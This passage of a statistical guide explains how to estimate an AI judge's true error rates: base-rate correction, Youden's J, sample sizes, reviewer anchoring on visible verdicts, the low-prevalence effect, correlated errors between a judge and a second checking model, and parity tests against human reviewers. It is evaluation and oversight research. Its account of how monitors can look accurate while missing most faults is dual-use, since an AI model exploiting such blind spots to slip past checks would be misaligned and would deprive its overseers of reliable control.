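share failed = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which earlier recovered the correct 2% from a failure rate of 2.96%. With the new failure rate of 6.8%, the result is (0.068 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.048 / 0.48 = 0.10, or 10%. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is Youden's J, the measure Fiedler used. W. J. Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. With no bad outputs, this judge would still fail 2% of outputs. Each percentage point of bad outputs adds 0.48 points, the value of J, to its failure rate.

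The correction formula does not use the old base rate, which makes it attractive for a team that has cut its checking. Lee and colleagues proved that the correction stays unbiased when the labelled data and the new data have different base rates, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. (They count correct answers as positives, so their "sensitivity" is specificity here.) They tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and they corrected its estimates of how often each of six models won. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true figure 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

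Those intervals reflect three sources of uncertainty. If a team observes the judge's failure rate on n outputs and estimates its error rates from m₁ bad and m₀ good ones, the variance of the corrected base rate is approximately

[ failed × (1 − failed) / n + (1 − base rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + base rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁ ] / J²

The variance is divided by J² because the correction divides the error by J. A half-point error in the uncorrected failure rate becomes an error of about one point when J is 0.48 and five points when J is 0.1. Variance is an average of squared errors, so it grows by a factor of 1/J², which is about 4 in the first case and 100 in the second. A judge with a low J flags bad outputs only slightly more often than good ones, and the correction magnifies the noise along with that small difference.

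Suppose the team measured its judge on 1,000 random outputs when the base rate was 2%, so the sample had 980 good outputs and 20 bad ones. The judge now marks 6.8% of a day's 10,000 outputs as bad. The estimated base rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, this is enough to show that bad outputs have become more common. About 85% of the estimate's variance comes from having measured the judge on only 20 bad outputs.

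### Where the correction breaks down

When bad outputs are rare, a small error in specificity can make the estimated base rate badly wrong. In the running example, the judge fails 2.96% of outputs. With a specificity of 98%, the correction gives the right base rate of 2%. With 99% it would give 4%, and with 97%, −0.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) similarly notes that false alarms cause most of the error in uncorrected rates when violations are rare.

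The correction sometimes produces impossible, negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined whether titles that AI models recommended were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity rested on three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether items from different peer reviews were similar. Its 164 labelled pairs gave a specificity of 96.8%, so any raw rate below 3.2% would have produced a negative estimate. The study set any negative estimate to zero, but this does not fix the cause, which is too few labels or error rates that no longer apply.

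The correction also needs a judge that does better than guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, and that responds to the faults being measured. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. When the observed failure rate is zero, the correction cannot recover a positive base rate, whatever values are used for sensitivity and specificity. The gate failed no conversations because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the LLM judge's assessments. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still failed none.

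As Li found with coding agents, error rates borrowed from different outputs can make the corrected figure less accurate than the raw one. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

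A team with fresh random checks can instead simply count the bad outputs in them. With 1,000 checks and a base rate of 2%, counting estimates the base rate to within about 0.9 percentage points either way. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same 1,000 labels, is accurate only to within about 2.0 points, even if the team knows exactly what share of all outputs the judge fails. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the count and adjusts it if the judge failed an unusually large or small share of the checked outputs. It is accurate to within about 0.8 points, so in this example the judge's verdicts improve the estimate only slightly.

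Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. On Chatbot Arena data, the Rogan–Gladen 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and the corrected estimate was not more precise than human labels alone for any of them, although it was for GPT-4.1-mini on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. But PPI++ needs labels from the current mix of outputs, and Lee and colleagues showed that basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the labels come from an older mix. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore mainly useful for provisional estimates between rounds of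 human checking when the mix may have changed.

### Choosing judges by J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should use J to choose between judges. J doesn't change with the base rate, and a judge that passes everything scores 0, however rare bad outputs are. J also determines how much of a real difference between products appears in the judge's verdicts. If one product has 2% bad outputs and another has 10%, the judge in the running example, with a J of 0.48, would show a difference of 0.48 × 8 = 3.84 percentage points. A judge with a J of 0.1 would show a difference of 0.8 points, which sampling noise could easily hide.

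They give an example from safety testing, with 83 violations among 1,000 labelled responses. One judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has the higher agreement rate, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. The data of Jain and colleagues show the same reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid comments and accepted 83.8% of valid ones, for a J of 0.37. A judge with the more typical rates of 25% and 96% has a J of 0.21, but its agreement rate with the experts would be about nine percentage points higher.

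Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each to find the judge that would best rank five models by how often they broke a rule. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. The simulated judges had error rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so many were far worse than any a company would consider. Balanced accuracy's advantage among realistic candidates could be larger or smaller.

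Ranking models is also a different task from deciding which outputs to release. J gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. In the running example, a point of sensitivity is 2 bad outputs a day and a point of specificity is 98 good ones, so choosing by J treats a miss as 49 times as serious as a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, the ratio falls to 9. The base rate sets these ratios, so they may be wrong for the business. A judge with 98% sensitivity and 50% specificity would also have a J of 0.48, but it would miss 4 bad outputs a day and wrongly fail 4,900 good ones. J is good for rejecting judges that can't tell good outputs from bad, but for the final choice a team needs both rates and its own view of how serious each error is.

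### Too few bad outputs to measure sensitivity

Both J and the Rogan–Gladen correction require an estimate of sensitivity, which can only be measured on bad outputs. If 2% of outputs are bad, 1,000 random checks will include about 20 bad ones, though chance could make that number anywhere from about 12 to 29. If the judge caught 10 of 20, its measured sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 73%. (This is the conservative "exact" binomial interval; the Wilson interval is 30% to 70%.) In the running example, the judge could therefore be missing anywhere from 54 to 146 bad outputs a day. The same 1,000 checks include about 980 good outputs, enough to measure specificity to within a percentage point.

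The number of checks rises steeply with the precision required. These figures use the textbook formula for a sensitivity near 50%:

| 95% margin of error for sensitivity | Bad outputs needed | Random checks at a 2% base rate | Random checks at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 24 | 1,200 | 240 |
| ±10 points | 96 | 4,800 | 960 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 19,200 | 3,840 |

At 2%, the last row means checking everything for nearly two full days. As outputs improve, it takes more checking to find out whether the judge can spot the bad ones. Expert labelling is also slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling the feedback of five models took 200 person-hours. They counted 330 invalid comments among about 5,060, so each invalid comment took about 36 minutes of expert time to find.

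A small sample can be enough to show that a judge is very poor. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied caught none of 23 defects, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval for its sensitivity at 14%. Showing that a judge is good enough to work alone takes a larger sample. A judge that catches 20 out of 20 defects could still have a sensitivity as low as 83%, which would mean 34 misses a day in the running example. To raise the lower limit to 95%, the judge would have to catch 72 out of 72, and finding that many defects would take about 3,600 random checks.

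Checking only the outputs that the judge failed would turn up bad outputs much faster, but it could never reveal the ones the judge missed. Oversampling suspect items can help if the analysis accounts for it. Pooling checks over time can also help. Ten rounds of 1,000 checks would supply about 200 bad outputs and narrow the margin of error to about seven points, but only if neither the judge nor the bad outputs changed over that time.

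## Errors in the human reviews used as the reference

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that reviewers are right. But reviewers who see the judge's verdict may accept it without much thought, and even those who don't see it may miss the same bad outputs the judge misses. Both raise measured agreement without making the judge more accurate.

### Visible verdicts and blind review

Census offices faced this problem long before AI, when clerks turned written answers, such as a description of someone's job, into numerical codes and other clerks verified the work. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, distinguishes dependent from independent verification. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first clerk's code and decides whether to change it, like a reviewer who is shown the judge's verdict. In independent verification, which corresponds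 to blind review, the verifier codes the same answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote settles any difference.

Statistics Sweden tested dependent verification on forms from the country's 1965 census, after results from the US Census Bureau had cast doubt on the method. Three skilled coders separately recoded a sample, and the majority code counted as correct. A person's relationship to the head of the household was easy to code. The original clerks had made 19 errors in 1,147 cases, and 9 remained after verification, a 53% reduction. Industry, a three-digit code, was much harder. The clerks had made 80 errors in 548 cases, and 53 remained, a reduction of only 34%. The net number of corrections would have suggested an error rate of about 5% for industry, but the clerks' actual rate was 14.6%.

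Lyberg warns that these figures may make the verifiers look worse than they were. The three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the industry cases, so some of the "errors" were codes that one of them had also chosen. But results were similar at the US National Center for Health Statistics. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris, 1984) reports that verifiers there who could see a wrong code accepted it up to 70% of the time. They almost never changed a correct one. Statistics Sweden often assumed, as a rule of thumb, that verifiers left 50% of wrong codes unchanged.

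With that rule of thumb, a judge that is wrong 4% of the time appears to be wrong 2% of the time. If reviewers never overturn a correct verdict, then

visible error rate = true error rate × share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn

The effect on the running example is larger than one would expect from the agreement rate. The judge makes 296 errors a day: 100 misses and 196 false alarms. Suppose reviewers see its verdicts and overturn half of the misses and half of the false alarms.

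| | True value | Value measured with visible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors a day | 296 | 148 |
| Agreement rate | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Base rate | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.72 |

The reviewers label 248 outputs as bad: the 100 that the judge correctly failed, the 98 false alarms they did not correct, and the 50 misses they noticed. The judge failed 198 of those 248, which gives a sensitivity of 80%. The 50 misses that the reviewers did not notice count as good outputs that the judge correctly passed. Reporting sensitivity and kappa alongside the agreement rate helps when the base rate is low, but it does not help here because the reference labels are wrong.

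A team could correct this bias by dividing the visible error rate by the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn, but it rarely knows that share, which varies with the difficulty of the task. If the visible error rate is 2%, the true rate is 4% when reviewers overturn half of the wrong verdicts, but 5.9% when they overturn 34%, as the Swedish verifiers did for industry.

Missed errors also weaken any rule that accepts or rejects work based on a sample. Harris gives the example of checking 90 records and accepting the batch if verifiers find no more than 7 wrong. If 14% of the records are wrong, the batch has a 5% chance of being accepted when verifiers notice every error and a 71% chance when they notice only half.

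### Experiments on anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

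Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the format. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 47 to 79 out of 100 when the researchers scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1's score rose from 44 to 79 in the same way. Each model's labels stayed the same, so the whole increase came from the change in the reference.

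Nothing about the workers' behaviour would have alerted a manager. They failed simple comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, and they felt more confident with them. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the difference. Some of the changes may have been improvements, because the themes were open to interpretation. Even so, the scores aren't independent evidence that the model was right, because the workers had already seen its answers.

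Expertise doesn't reliably prevent anchoring, even where there is a correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
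|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages directly to clinical practice because the AI system was simulated. The 30% error rate is also ten times that of the judge in the running example, and people might defer more, or less, to a system that is rarely wrong.

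A smaller experiment gives some reason to trust senior reviewers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

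A team can limit the cost of blind review by using it only for the sample used to evaluate the judge, and showing reviewers the judge's verdict everywhere else. Dependent verification is cheaper and less disruptive, as Lyberg acknowledges, and it still removes some errors. But its corrections shouldn't be used to estimate the judge's accuracy. They also shouldn't be used to estimate how well reviewers agree with one another, which some teams use as a benchmark for the judge, because reviewers who follow the same suggestions will agree more often.

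### Rare errors are easier to miss

Reviewers can still be inattentive when the verdict is hidden from them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people may stop searching sooner, become more reluctant to call something a target, or look less at the features that would reveal one. Some misses also happen because people get used to pressing "no" and respond too quickly.

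Professionals also miss a larger share of cases when cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave mammogram readers the same cancers in two settings, according to HealthManagement.org's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The readers missed 30% of them in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common.

How often people miss a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of banned item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewing AI outputs is similar, faults that occur in 2% of outputs could be harder to catch when they are of dozens of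 different kinds than when they are all of one familiar kind. This is an extrapolation, because these studies all involve visual search, and checking an answer for factual errors is a different task.

If the effect does carry over, a better judge can lead reviewers to notice a smaller share of the bad outputs it misses. In the running example, people who read only the outputs that the judge passed would see 100 bad ones among 9,704, or about 1%. Suppose they notice 70. Then a new version of the judge raises its sensitivity from 50% to 90%, leaving 20 bad outputs among 9,624, or 0.2%, and the reviewers notice only 40% of them, or 8. The upgrade is still worthwhile, because the number of bad outputs that get past both judge and reviewers falls from 30 a day to 12. But the misses that reviewers report fall almost ninefold, from 70 to 8, while the judge's actual misses fall fivefold, from 100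 to 20. A team that relied on the reported misses would overrate the new judge and might cut review too far.

### Seeding known errors

Many countries require Threat Image Projection to keep airport screeners alert. The software puts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies screeners as soon as they spot the fake. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take more training.

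*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of seeding also helps people find real targets. Students searched 250 displays of similar shapes for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed the answer after each extra display. In a later experiment with two rare targets and eye tracking, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

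The gain depended on which letters the researchers seeded. When people searched for both T and O but every seeded display contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other letter. The eye tracking may explain why, since people looked at about the same number of shapes with or without seeding (16 or 17 out of 24) but looked first at those resembling the letter they had seen most often.

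Other remedies have mostly failed. According to Becker and colleagues, the effect persisted when researchers tried making people wait before answering, splitting each display in two, and showing people which parts they had not yet looked at. Evidence on using two searchers is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier form of seeding, which used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection but also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

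A team that reviews AI outputs can also use seeding to estimate the share of wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn, which is the number missing from the correction for visible verdicts. The team puts known bad outputs in the queue, each marked as a pass, and counts how many of those passes the reviewers overturn. If they overturn 50 out of 100, an observed error rate of 2% implies a true rate of about 4%, or 3.4% to 5% given the uncertainty in the 50%. This correction assumes that reviewers overturn misses and false alarms equally often. The team also has to leave the seeded outputs out of the agreement rate and keep them from reaching users.

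Seeding enough errors to change what reviewers expect adds substantially to the work. Raising the share of bad outputs from 1% to 10% in a queue of 1,000 takes 100 seeded ones, which is a tenth more to review. More seriously, a team can seed only the kinds of error it already knows about. If both the judge and the reviewers overlook a certain fault, nobody will think to seed it, and the reviewers' score on the seeded errors will be higher than their true detection rate.

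### When the judge is right and the reviewer is wrong

Reviewers' mistakes can also make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose blind reviewers in the running example catch all 200 bad outputs but wrongly fail 1% of the good ones. That adds 98 outputs to those labelled bad, and the judge correctly passes 96 of them. Its agreement rate drops from 97.0% to 96.1%, and its measured sensitivity from 50% to 34%. Sensitivity falls this much because good outputs far outnumber bad ones, so even a low rate of wrongful fails can add many good outputs to those labelled bad.

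The usual solution is adjudication, in which a second reviewer decides the disputed cases. This reviewer also shouldn't see the earlier verdicts, because someone who sees them may follow the judge or side with a colleague. The verdict that the second reviewer disagrees with is probably the mistaken one. For example, if the judge passed an output and both reviewers failed it, the judge was probably wrong.

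Majority decisions are less reliable when one reviewer disagrees, as death-certificate coding shows. At the US National Center for Health Statistics, three coders worked independently and the majority decided the code. A study that Harris describes found that the chosen code was correct 98.5% of the time when all three agreed, but slightly less than 80% when only two did. In 1982, the centre switched to two coders, with a third for disagreements. Lyberg cites tests of occupation coding in which the majority code was wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Two coders who hadn't read a new instruction could outvote one who had. Majority decisions therefore need reviewers of similar skill and questions with a single right answer.

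Adjudicating only the disagreements creates a further bias. Outputs on which judge and reviewer agree are not rechecked, so adjudication can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. Suppose a blind reviewer overlooks 40 of the 100 bad outputs that the judge missed and 10 of the 100 that it caught. The reviewer also wrongly fails 98 good outputs, 2 of which the judge failed too, and the two disagree on 360 outputs in total.

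| Reference label | Agreement rate | Judge's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 97.0% | 50% |
| One blind reviewer | 96.4% | 37% |
| Perfect adjudication of the 360 disagreements | 97.5% | 63% |
| A coin toss for each disagreement | 98.2% | 71% |

Perfect adjudication corrects every mistake that only the reviewer made, but it leaves the 40 misses and 2 false alarms that the reviewer and the judge share, so the judge looks better than it is. Settling disagreements by coin toss would make the judge look even better, because half of them would go its way by luck, so a rise in agreement after adjudication is not evidence that the adjudicator was competent.

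To avoid this, the team can mix a random sample of the agreed outputs in with the disputed ones, without telling the adjudicator which are which. The team then weights each sampled agreement by the number of agreements it represents. This is slow when shared errors are rare. In the example, 42 of the 9,640 agreements are wrong, so checking 1,000 of them would turn up about four errors.

### A second model in place of the reviewer

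A reviewer's misses have little effect on the estimate of the judge's sensitivity if they are unrelated to the judge's misses. Suppose the judge catches 100 of 200 bad outputs, and a blind reviewer overlooks 30% of bad outputs whether or not the judge caught them. The reviewer would correctly label 70 of the judge's 100 catches and 70 of its 100 misses, so the measured sensitivity would still be 50%, although the base rate would look too low. The sensitivity estimate becomes too high when the judge and reviewer tend to overlook the same outputs, so a team that replaces the reviewer with a second AI model to save money has to consider how often the two models miss the same ones.

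Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of a program written independently from one specification and ran a million tests. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models can also interpret a task in similar ways. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels scored 62 against GPT-4's, while neither model scored above 47 against people working unaided.

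Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure of this similarity called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement depends on how accurate the models are instead of how often they use each verdict. The researchers defined it for multiple-choice questions. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it gives the options, averaged over all questions. For expected agreement, let a and b be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, then

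expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A positive value means they make the same mistakes more often than independent models would, and a negative value means less often.

With plain pass or fail verdicts, a and b are just the models' accuracies and the last factor is 1. If a second model is as accurate as the judge in the running example, each is right on 97.04% of outputs, and they would agree 94.3% of the time if they were independent. If they instead agree 99% of the time, CAPA is (0.990 − 0.943) / (1 − 0.943), or about 0.83. They disagree on 100 outputs, and since each is wrong on 296, both must be wrong on 246. The second model would expose 50 of the judge's 296 errors, compared with about 287 if its errors were independent. The 99% agreement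 therefore means that the second model is a poor check on the judge, though a manager might take it as confirmation that the judge is right.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and CAPA, a measure of that resemblance. Part of this was deserved, because models similar to a good judge also tend to be good. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was weaker but remained for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

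In a comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The comparison only paired models from different developers, so using a second model from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

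## Testing whether a model can replace a reviewer

Several statistical tests compare the judge with the people it would replace, using those people's agreement with one another as the benchmark instead of a fixed threshold. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed one of them, the alternative annotator test, or alt-test. An annotator is someone who labels examples, and corresponds to a reviewer here.

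### How the alternative annotator test works

Suppose the judge and three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Cara, have each labelled the same random sample of outputs. The test first leaves Ana out and uses Ben and Cara as the standard. For each output, Ana's score is the share of Ben and Cara's verdicts that match hers, and the judge's score is the share that match its own. If all three reviewers failed an output that the judge passed, Ana scores 1 and the judge scores 0. For numerical ratings, the scores depend on the distance from Ben's and Cara's ratings instead of exact matches.

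The next step is to calculate two "advantage probabilities". The judge's is the share of outputs on which it scores at least as high as Ana, and Ana's is the share on which she scores at least as high as the judge. Ties count for both. The judge beats Ana if a paired t-test shows, at the 5% significance level, that

Ana's advantage probability − judge's advantage probability < ε

The judge costs less than Ana, so the allowance ε (epsilon) lets it be somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers.

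The team then repeats the comparison for Ben and Cara. Three comparisons give the judge three chances of a lucky win, so the test applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins. With three reviewers, it sorts the three p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027 instead of 0.05. If the middle p-value is no higher than 0.018, for example, the judge beats at least two reviewers. The judge passes the test if its winning rate, the share of reviewers it beats, is at least 0.5.

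Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators, because two can't form a consensus for the judge to match. They found that 50 to 100 items were usually enough, or 100 to 150 with an allowance of 0.1.

The test was run on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. All six are long out of date, so their results are only of historical interest. When the prompt contained no examples, no model passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations, or on SummEval, where experts rated summaries. With four labelled examples in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini reached average winning rates of 0.59 and 0.77 on SummEval. No model passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompting methods tried.

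These results also show that a model can pass without high accuracy. GPT-4o passed on WAX, a dataset about how pairs of words are related, though it matched the majority label on only 38% of items. It failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority on 68%. The WAX annotators were crowdworkers choosing among 16 labels, and any two of them agreed only 33% of the time. The MT-Bench experts chose among three labels and agreed 66% of the time.

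### A pass means parity with individual reviewers

A judge that passes the test is about as close to the group as its individual members are, after the allowance, but the test doesn't limit how many bad outputs the judge misses. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara never make a mistake and label 100 outputs, two of which are bad. The judge in the running example would typically disagree with them on about three outputs, so the gap in advantage probabilities would be 0.03. It would pass with any of the recommended allowances, despite missing half of all bad outputs. A judge that approved every output would disagree with them on only two and pass more easily. At a base rate of 2%, 36% of samples of 50 outputs and 13% of samples of 100 contain no bad outputs at all.

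Calderon and colleagues recognise this flaw. When the experts in SummEval rated whether summaries were consistent with their source, 89% of the majority ratings were 5 out of 5, so a model that always answered 5 would pass. Mistral came close to always answering 5. It was the only model whose ratings were as lopsided as the experts', and its advantage probability for consistency was 0.87, against about 0.45 for the others. Yet across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12.

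Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is. When verdicts are pass or fail, this makes the good outputs together count as much as the bad ones. If the reviewers are flawless, the advantage probability of the judge in the running example becomes (0.50 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.74, which is its balanced accuracy. The gap is now 0.26, which exceeds every recommended allowance. For a judge that passes everything, the gap is 0.50.

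The weighting makes the test much less precise when one label is rare. Its effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 2 of 100 outputs are bad, each bad output has a weight of 50 and each good one about 1, so the effective sample size is only 8. Raising it to 78 takes about 1,000 outputs, including 20 bad ones. The advice to label 50 to 100 items therefore gives too small a sample for testing a judge of rare faults.

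### The effect of the allowance and the choice of reviewers

The allowance, ε, matters even when labels are balanced. A judge could disagree with three unanimous experts on 13 of 100 outputs and still pass with ε at 0.2, but on only 5 with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues give experts the larger allowance because their time is expensive and their labels are reliable, which makes them hard to match. The test is therefore most lenient towards a judge that would replace the most accurate people.

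In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with four of the models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A team that sets ε between those limits after seeing the results can therefore often choose whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, for example by the cost of annotation mistakes. For a team cutting review, that cost should matter more than reviewers' salaries. They also suggest requiring a winning rate above 0.5 when the stakes are high.

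The choice of reviewers also affects whether a judge passes. Calderon and colleagues simulated reviewers and judges who sometimes gave a random label instead of the correct one. When both did so equally often, the judge passed with an allowance (ε) of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but not with an allowance below 0.1. When the reviewers were much less reliable than the judge, it passed even with no allowance. A test of relative quality should work this way, but it also means that a company could help its judge pass by choosing careless reviewers. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish how well the reviewers agreed with one another and, if they agreed poorly, to label more items and use an allowance of 0.1 or less.

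Matching human reviewers can be a low standard, even when the reviewers are conscientious. If each of them misses 30% of bad outputs, as the mammogram readers did in ordinary clinical work, a judge that also misses 30% matches them. In the running example, that judge would miss 60 bad outputs a day.

Parity with one reviewer also doesn't justify replacing a panel. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss 30% of bad outputs, and the majority decides. The panel misses a bad output only when at least two reviewers miss it, which happens with 22% of bad outputs, or 43 a day. A judge as good as any one of the reviewers would miss 60 a day.

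A team with more trustworthy labels can avoid some of these problems by using those labels as the standard. One version of the alt-test compares how well the judge and ordinary reviewers match a single expert. Another compares how well they match known correct answers and sets ε to 0, so the judge beats a reviewer only if it is significantly better. Both versions still measure the judge relative to reviewers, so they don't give its rate of misses.

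### Measuring how agreement changes

Another approach is to replace one person with the judge and measure whether the group agrees less. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) call their version a statistical Turing test. They replaced each annotator in turn with GPT-4o mini and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the whole group. The model passed if the average alpha stayed within a margin of the original, above or below. They based the margin on how much alpha differed between two separate groups of people.

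GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings but failed on judging whether political statements were true. The failure is hard to interpret because alpha was almost the same with people alone (0.098) as with the model in the group (0.100), and the margin was small and varied a lot between runs. Replacing one person also has little effect on alpha in a large group. In the political dataset's group of 43 annotators, replacing one person's labels with random ones lowered alpha only to 0.090. The film result also has a problem, because the p-values tended to fall as the researchers resampled their data more times, although resampling adds no new information.

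*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) points out that a test of equivalence can also reject a judge for increasing agreement. It proposes a one-sided test that lets agreement rise by any amount but fall only slightly. The test also allows different people to label different items, as they do in many companies, provided each item has at least three human labels.

The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the judge's. It then calculates alpha for the human panel and for the mixed one. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

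alpha with the judge + 0.1 × (1 − alpha without the judge) > alpha without the judge

The judge may increase the panel's disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by up to 10%. The more closely the reviewers agree, the less disagreement the judge may add, which is the opposite of giving experts a larger allowance.

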